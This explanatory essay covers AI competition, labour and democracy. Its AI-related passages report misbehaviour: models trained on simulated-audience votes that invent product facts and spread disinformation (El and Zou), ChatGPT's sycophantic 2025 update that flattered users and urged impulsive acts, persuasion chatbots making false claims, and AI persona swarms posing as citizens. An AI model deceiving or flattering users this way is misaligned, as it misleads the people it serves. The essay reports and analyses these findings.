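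To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages from each model before and after training. The table shows the results of text feedback for misleading sales claims and for figures that did not appear in the source, which they count as disinformation.

| Task | Model | Votes won against the untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
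| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that populist language became more common in the speeches, as did encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in the posts. Across the five measures and two models, harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama's invented figures on social media.

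The examples are mundane. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

El and Zou's abstract gives relative increases, which make the effect sound larger. The most striking, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a real change, but the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the model with that rise in disinformation gained only 2.4 points.

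Most of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales must have come from something other than deception, such as livelier writing, unless the grader missed a lot of subtle exaggeration. Even if every pitch flagged as misleading had won every vote, those pitches would account for only about 1.3 points of the gain. A company could therefore filter out the false claims and keep most of the extra sales, but it may have little reason to pay for the filter.

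### What a simulated audience can show

A simulated audience lets researchers run thousands of contests cheaply and compare the same model before and after training. Researchers can use it to show that a kind of feedback pushes a model in a particular direction, but not how real people would respond over time, because the simulated customers never receive the watch case, send it back or warn anyone else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish invented facts, which could weaken the effect.

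The one test on people supports the sales gain. In 925 choices between pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama, participants preferred the trained version 520 times (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. Participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test shows that the persuasion carried over to humans but not whether they would have tolerated the deception.

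El and Zou also repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more votes. On average, misleading sales claims rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So the link between winning and misbehaving depends partly on the audience. GPT-4o-mini simulated both audiences, so their judgments may reflect that model's biases.

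That last weakness would matter less if people let AI assistants shop for them, because a seller's model would then be competing for the approval of other models, as in the experiment.

Developers can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job as unsafe. It accepted the sales and social media tasks, and nobody could stop them from training the open models on all three.

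### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made one of the company's models flatter users more. Developers train such models by rating their answers on several scales, known as reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI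 examined it separately.

The decision to launch was a second round of selection. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and chose to trust the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

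OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so this is a good example of a trait that spread against its maker's stated wishes. It is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI didn't mention rivals in its explanation, and a monopolist that trained on thumbs-up clicks could have made the same mistake. But competition gives companies a reason to want those clicks, since users who dislike one chatbot can easily switch to another.

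The quick reversal is encouraging, but it depended on the flattery being obvious. A milder version that pleased people every day while making their decisions slightly worse over a year might have stayed in use. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to block launches over sycophancy even when users' ratings are good.

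### A race to build the first powerful AI

Companies that develop AI may also take fewer safety precautions to finish before their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

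A team's "enmity" e is how much it minds losing to a rival. It ranges from 0, where the team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

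s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, so the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears.

Information can make matters worse. If the two hostile teams know their own skill, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. When everyone's skill is public, a leader can be careful if it has a big lead, but has to take risks to stay ahead of a close rival.

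These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and leaves out customers, courts and second chances. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and can lose business over a bad one. The model is more useful for showing that the danger might be lower with fewer competitors, less hostility between them, or technology in which skipping precautions saves little time.

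### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has changed its safety promises partly because of competitive pressure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause if it could not meet that standard. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

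Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained a risk that Anthropic has not. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

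Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite not only to competition but also to tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone. The company gave different reasons for its smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level in advance, which it said would add needless complexity. In May it stopped requiring its current security level to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by the few employees capable of it would hardly affect the risk.

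Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now regarded all such commitments as worthless. This loss of trust is a drawback of the policy change, because a promise to be careful if others are careful works only if the others believe it.

OpenAI has also made its caution depend on what its competitors do. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

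Anthropic then slowed down alone. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

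Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. But the rise is poor evidence that they reward safety, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### When competition rewards care

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect, but concedes that commercial pressure towards the bottom is "very real".

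Some independent evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023, and several governments later required such frameworks. But copying a framework is easier than delaying a product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low, and that Anthropic also pushes others to build more powerful AI sooner by staying in front. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

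Business customers should push developers toward reliability more than the public does, because they can test a model before buying it and they bear the consequences of its mistakes. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes, for example, has a strong reason to choose the most accurate model. But Amodei's passing remark about customers is only weak evidence of how much this affects developers, and he has a stake in the answer.

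Whom the mistakes hurt also matters. A retailer will pay for a model that keeps its stock records accurate, but it has less reason to pay for one that refuses to falsely describe a watch case as silicone, because the false claim may help make the sale and the customer ends up with the wrong case.

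## Would democracy weaken if most people's work were no longer needed?

Companies that compete on cost have a reason to replace workers with AI wherever AI is cheaper. If most of them did so, people might lose political influence as well as pay. The argument is that the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for their work) would fall as AI replaced workers. Governments would then collect less tax from workers and need fewer of them as soldiers and officials, so rulers would have less reason to care what citizens want.

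Each step could fail even if the one before it holds. New jobs might replace the old ones, or workers might get a smaller share of a much larger total income. Governments could tax profits instead of wages, and people without jobs could still vote their rulers out.

### When AI replaces workers and when it helps them

AI substitutes for workers when an employer uses it instead of them, and complements them when it makes the rest of their work more valuable. The same program can do both. Suppose a firm has five accountants who each spend four days a week on bookkeeping and one day advising clients. If AI takes over the bookkeeping, one accountant can give all the advice the five gave before, so the firm needs only one unless cheaper advice attracts more clients. The firm needs three accountants if demand for advice triples, and has to hire a sixth if demand grows sixfold.

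A falling labour share does not always make workers poorer. If a country's income doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, workers' pay rises from $60 billion to $80 billion. But the total income of people who own companies, land or machines triples, from $40 billion to $120 billion. Workers could live better than before and still lose influence to owners.

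### Ten firms that automate too much

Owners can lose from automation too, because the workers they replace are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how competition can push firms to automate even when they all foresee this loss.

In a hypothetical market, ten equal firms sell to the same customers, including one another's workers. Replacing one worker with AI saves a firm $20,000 a year. The worker then spends less, which reduces the ten firms' combined profit by $50,000, split evenly among them. The firm that replaced the worker loses only $5,000 of this, so it gains $15,000 overall. The other nine lose $45,000 between them, so the ten firms together lose $30,000.

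If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $50,000, ending up $30,000 worse off. A firm that refused to replace a worker would do even worse, because it would lose $45,000 from its rivals' layoffs and save nothing. The firms are in the same position as the two travel insurers that both stopped checking their assistants' promises.

More competition makes the problem worse. A firm with no rivals would bear the whole $50,000 loss and keep the worker. With two firms, each would bear $25,000, which is still more than it would save by replacing the worker. With three, each would bear about $16,700, and replacing the worker would become profitable.

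The example works only if AI is just moderately cheaper than the worker. If each replacement saved $60,000, the ten firms together would gain $10,000, although the worker would still lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms can automate too much even then, if each additional task is harder to automate than the last. In one illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the firms' products. Firms in a very competitive market then automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

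All this assumes that nobody spends the savings on the firms' products, and economists disagree about how far that is true. Some of the money that a firm stops paying a worker goes to the firm's owners, who may spend or invest it, and the rest goes to the AI supplier, which pays engineers, builders and power companies. If all of it came back to the ten firms, their sales would not have to fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for owners spending their savings on the firms' products and find that the problem shrinks but usually remains. In the ten-firm example, owners who spent all $20,000 of their savings this way would replace less than half of the lost $50,000. But the model covers only one industry, so it leaves out most of the spending by people who earn more because of AI.

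In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model a whole economy and reach a less gloomy conclusion. They agree that automation can cause a slump, because it moves income from workers to richer people who save more of it. But if the central bank cuts interest rates enough, companies invest more and the slump becomes a boom. Workers eventually consume more than before, because output grows by enough to outweigh the fall in their share of it.

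The central bank could face two obstacles. At first, companies will employ everyone only if wages fall relative to prices, and because employers rarely cut pay, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest that governments also subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour. They stress that they are not predicting a slump.

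Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated task. In the example, it would be $45,000 per replaced worker, the amount the other nine firms lose. They argue that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would raise living standards without changing any firm's reason to automate. The market does not correct the problem by itself in either model, and the remedies in both papers would make workers cheaper relative to AI.

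Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs so far may be too small for the effect to show up. The sign would be profits falling while companies lay off many people, since cutting costs normally raises profits.

### What the jobs data show

The American labour share is lower than ever, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. But most of the decline came before ChatGPT was released. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

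Economists disagree about how much of the long decline in workers' share of income is due to weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Recent productivity growth doesn't settle the question either. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

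In December, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that pay and benefits made up less than half of the country's income. The 49.6% and 52.8% figures use different measures, so the gap between them does not show a three-point drop in one quarter.

American employment is weak but has not collapsed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an average hour of work bought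 slightly less than a year earlier.

The November job losses have plausible explanations other than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker warns against reading too much into one month. He says that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. AI also creates some jobs, at least for now. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

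Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he also saw signs of AI replacing workers, especially young and inexperienced ones, in some sectors. A company can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off, so this kind of substitution could go on for some time before it raised overall unemployment much. National totals rule out mass unemployment so far, but they cannot show whether AI has had a modest effect, because they do not separate it from the effects of interest rates or immigration.

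Many economists think governments should prepare anyway. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence letter organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories named large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and called for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The letter is good evidence that prominent economists take the first step of the argument seriously. But because its main sentences are hedged with "may" and "could", people with very different forecasts could all sign it.

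### Governments that do not need their citizens' money

Governments rely heavily on taxing work. In 2023 the US government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes, according to *Extinction-level capitalism*, by the lawyer and designer Butterick. These figures somewhat overstate this reliance, because people also pay income tax on investment income.

If $100 of wages taxed at 25% turns into $100 of profit taxed at 15%, the government collects $15 instead of $25. Raising the tax on profits to 25% would make up the difference, and so would profits growing by two-thirds. So AI wouldn't necessarily bankrupt a government. But the government might come to depend on a few large companies instead of millions of workers, and political scientists have long studied what happens when a state doesn't need much money from its citizens.

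A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, who developed the idea in the 1980s, argued that such a government can buy support by handing out money and jobs. Because it taxes citizens little, they have a weaker claim to a say in how it governs. Michael Ross later compared many countries and found that those rich in oil tended to be less democratic. He suggested two reasons besides low taxes and handouts. Oil money can pay for security forces, and an oil economy can grow without the educated, specialised workers who often demand democracy.

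Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute that oil makes countries less democratic. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it sold any oil, so comparing it with Denmark reveals little about what oil did to it. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally have this effect.

Rentier states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person each year. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea reduced them only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because autocrats spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. People can therefore have leverage over a government that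 does not need their taxes, although Omanis still cannot vote out their ruler.

Norway is the most encouraging case. When it found oil in the 1960s, it already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It saved much of the money in a public fund that now holds more than $2 trillion, and it remained a democracy. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that established democracies could cope with great wealth from AI. However, only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil. The government still needs most Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so Norway cannot show what would happen if their work were no longer needed.

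Butterick's counterexample is Venezuela, a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, spent oil money on popular social programmes and used the resulting support to take control of the courts and abolish term limits. But Venezuela had also depended on oil during its democratic decades, so oil alone cannot explain the decline of its democracy.

Some writers on AI call their version of this problem the "intelligence curse". They expect a few companies and governments to control the most capable AI and to earn their money from it instead of from people's work. These owners would then get no return from schools and hospitals, because they would no longer need educated, healthy workers. Parents might still want human teachers, but parents without wages could not pay for them, and the government would gain nothing by paying for them.

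These writers think AI could be worse for democracy than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and fight its wars, but AI and robots might do both. They might also put down the kind of revolt that autocrats now fear. Even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop industries that employ people, because oil will eventually run out or lose its value, but the owners of AI face no such deadline.

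The comparison works only if AI earns its owners far more than it costs to provide. Some oil does because it is scarce and cheap to pump, but AI might not. Barr described a future in which competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", so that small businesses everywhere can use it. Many people could still lose their jobs in that future, but no government could fund itself from AI companies that barely covered their costs.

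Tax records would show whether a country was moving towards the intelligence curse. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. The budgets of rich democracies would have to change a great deal to resemble a petrostate's.

### Office workers and company towns

The Nobel-winning economist Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, worries more about who runs large organisations than about who pays for the state. Myerson starts from the pandemic, when some people could work from home and others had to go out. He calls the first group "networkers", who receive, process and pass on information, and the second "caretakers", who look after things and people in a particular place.

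Earlier inventions mostly favoured networkers. Motors replaced muscle power, while the telegraph and its successors made it easier to manage distant operations, so companies and governments hired far more people to handle information. Myerson suggests that this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread in the twentieth century. AI could reduce the demand for networkers because it can learn from records of their work. Large organisations would then need fewer people to direct them, and many former office workers would move into caretaking jobs.

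A government that wants to do something illegal usually needs many officials to go along with it, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. If AI handled the paperwork, the government would need fewer accomplices. This danger does not depend on tax revenue, so it could arise even in a country where everyone had a job.

The history is the weaker part of Myerson's argument. Democracy and office work spread during the same century, but so did schooling, cities and trade unions. Myerson claims only that the middle class "may have contributed". India has been a democracy for most of the time since independence, even though most Indians worked on farms for much of that period. Caretakers also have power, because a strike by nurses or train drivers can do more immediate damage than one by marketing managers, at least until robots can do the nurses' and drivers' jobs too.

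Myerson also fears that people will invest less in their own education if employers pay less for human intelligence, and suggests taxing AI to subsidise schooling. The subsidy would help preserve an informed electorate even if the extra schooling never led to better-paid work.

Butterick focuses on how people without jobs would get what they need. If AI companies become as profitable as they hope and share some of the gains, they could hand out benefits themselves, governments could tax the companies and spend the money, or AI could make most goods very cheap. Butterick thinks the companies will prefer to provide the benefits directly, as employers did in the company towns of nineteenth-century America. Citizens might then side with the companies in any conflict with the government.

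Private benefits would also come with weaker rights. As Butterick points out, the American constitution protects free speech, so the government cannot stop someone's unemployment payments for criticising it. A private company could generally cut off its critics unless a law or contract forbade it. A person who depended on the company for food and health care would have a strong reason not to criticise it.

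Workers have won political battles against powerful industries before, but Butterick doubts that they could again. In the past, industry needed their labour and politicians needed their votes. Workers replaced by AI would have only their votes, and they would depend on the companies they wanted to restrain.

Butterick is co-counsel in lawsuits against AI companies and so is not a neutral observer, but the point about private benefits does not depend on trusting the author. The prediction that companies will provide these benefits directly is more doubtful. Butterick calls it "inconceivable" that American AI companies would consent to high taxes, but companies have to pay a tax that lawmakers pass and courts enforce, whether or not they consent.

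### Votes, courts and property

People who lose their jobs keep their vote, their right to sue, and whatever they own, including houses and pension funds that may hold shares in AI companies. Pensioners show how much the vote can matter. Most no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies hesitate to cut their benefits because there are many of them and they vote.

The comparison with pensioners is limited because they live alongside a working population that pays much of the cost of supporting them and expects to retire too. If few people worked, most voters would depend on taxes paid by a small number of companies and their owners. These voters would form a large majority with a common interest in keeping those taxes high. But a majority can use its power only while elections remain fair and officials carry out the result, and rich companies might use their money to change the rules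 before the majority acts.

Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI helped swing November's midterm elections in the United States. So AI can become an election issue before it causes mass unemployment, which would give a democracy time to set up taxes and benefits while companies and the state still need workers. But we can't tell from this election how much influence the same voters would have once their work was no longer needed.

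Even a determined government might struggle to tax companies that can move. Norway did not have this problem when it taxed oil companies, because they could not move the oil abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if only one country taxed automation, companies might automate abroad instead, and they suggest international agreements or border charges. Countries that use AI but have no large AI companies of their own would be in an even harder position, since their workers could lose jobs to systems whose profits arise mainly in another country.

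## Can AI distort what citizens believe and what governments hear?

Elections protect voters only if voters can find out what their government is doing and the government can find out what voters want. AI could interfere with both.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) treats government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens tell the government what they want by voting, commenting, suing or protesting. In the processing stage, officials, legislators and judges turn these demands into decisions. In the feedback stage, the government announces and explains the decisions, and people's objections become new input. If a city plans to cut a bus route, for example, passengers complain, the transport office weighs their complaints against the cost and publishes its reasons, and passengers can dispute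 those reasons before the next budget.

The draft lists seven ways in which AI could damage this loop.

| Threat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of looking at a problem |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that agree with their users make each person's views harder to change |
| Congested bureaucracy | Agencies receive more submissions than their staff can read |
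| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check and correct it |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI also get the values its developer built into it |
| Power concentration | Governments depend less on citizens as AI replaces their work and cooperation |

Better-behaved models would help with only some of these problems. Even a perfectly honest assistant can help a million people write to the same office. The training that makes models polite and inoffensive also tends to make them sound alike.

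### How far a chatbot can move an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. They involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

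Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant, which many people had expected to be the most dangerous technique, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over generic ones, or for interactive messages. In the British experiments, however, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

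The most persuasive settings also produced more errors. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but telling one version of GPT-4o to supply facts cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to invent facts was no more convincing. The errors may occur because a model that makes 25 claims in a short chat runs out of good ones.

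Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on the 2024 US presidential election. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, although a small rise in support need not change anyone's vote. In a similar test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, though all had instructions to stick to facts.

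AI can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the AI was limited to replies as short and slow as theirs, which suggests that AI's advantage comes mainly from supplying more information. Participants were also bad at detecting false claims, since whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

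Most of the effect wore off. After five to ten months, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys, whereas few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If a chatbot moved its users by 3 points but reached only 2% of voters, average support would rise by 0.06 points. If 40% of voters consulted assistants that all moved them 3 points in the same direction, it would rise by 1.2 points. Small biases in popular assistants could therefore sway an electorate more than a very persuasive campaign chatbot that few people use.

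### Opinions that converge and opinions that harden

Popular assistants could narrow public debate without trying to persuade anyone. Developers train them to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe, which favours familiar, uncontroversial ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which texts by language models contained less varied ideas than texts by people. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model's help shifted their own views towards the model's.

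Suppose a councillor, a journalist and a tenants' group each ask the same assistant why rents are high, and it gives them all the same three causes. They may disagree about those three and never discuss a fourth. This monoculture of ideas is harder to notice than a newspaper's bias, because the conversations are private, while rival newspapers can read each other and point out what was left out.

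Some convergence is useful, since people need common terms to argue at all. Developers have a reason to make models more inventive, because scientists want new ideas from them. But a government press office or a bank's lawyers will usually prefer safe, conventional wording, so demand for variety is weakest in some of the places where public language originates.

Assistants could also harden the views people already have, especially if they flatter their users, as ChatGPT briefly did in 2025. An assistant that remembers past conversations could keep agreeing with its user for years and get better at finding reasons that suit them. This could happen even as assistants narrow the way people frame an issue. Two neighbours might both see rents as a choice between blaming immigration and blaming planning rules, because their assistants framed the issue that way, and each become surer of a different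 answer.

This is also open to doubt. People have always sought out agreeable sources, and researchers have found that earlier fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were exaggerated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that hardening would become a problem for society only if assistants replaced sources that expose people to disagreement, if long-term memory became common, and if companies earned more by keeping users than by correcting them. They support their argument with short experiments, which cannot show the effects of years of agreement from an assistant.

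The persuasion experiments also show that AI can lead people to reconsider their views. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. But those AIs had instructions to change people's minds, and a company that wants its customers to come back has little reason to give its assistant the same instructions.

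### Crowds that don't exist

People also judge an idea by how many others seem to share it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that pose as independent citizens. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. By their definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

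If 40 of the 100 members of a town forum support a new road, and an operator adds 50 convincing fake accounts that also support it, support appears to rise from 40% to 60% (90 of 150). Residents who think that most of their neighbours want the road may change their minds or stop objecting. A large group can be wiser than an expert when its members judge independently, but the 50 accounts express only one judgement.

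Older bot networks were often easy to detect because they posted the same text at the same time. An AI swarm could give each persona its own slang, interests and posting hours, and test thousands of versions of a message to see which works best. It could also harass a journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous, or fill websites with false stories so that future models might learn from them. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already appears to publish for this purpose, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

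Much of the paper is a forecast. Its main historical example is the fake Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 US election. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. AI-run accounts might still struggle to find an audience, because they would have to attract real followers.

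Propagandists have already used AI to place false stories in the news. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to find swarms by looking for accounts that coordinate suspiciously, which doesn't require deciding which opinions are true. But real grassroots campaigns coordinate too, and a detector strict enough to catch a convincing swarm may silence some of them. Platforms may also be reluctant to search thoroughly, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers.

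### What AI did in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in November's midterm elections than ever before. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported that researchers had found 33 political ads made or altered with AI by May and at least 164 by early September. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the count had passed 220 by mid-October and that most of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

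The Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the country's most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists still see a lot to experiment with.

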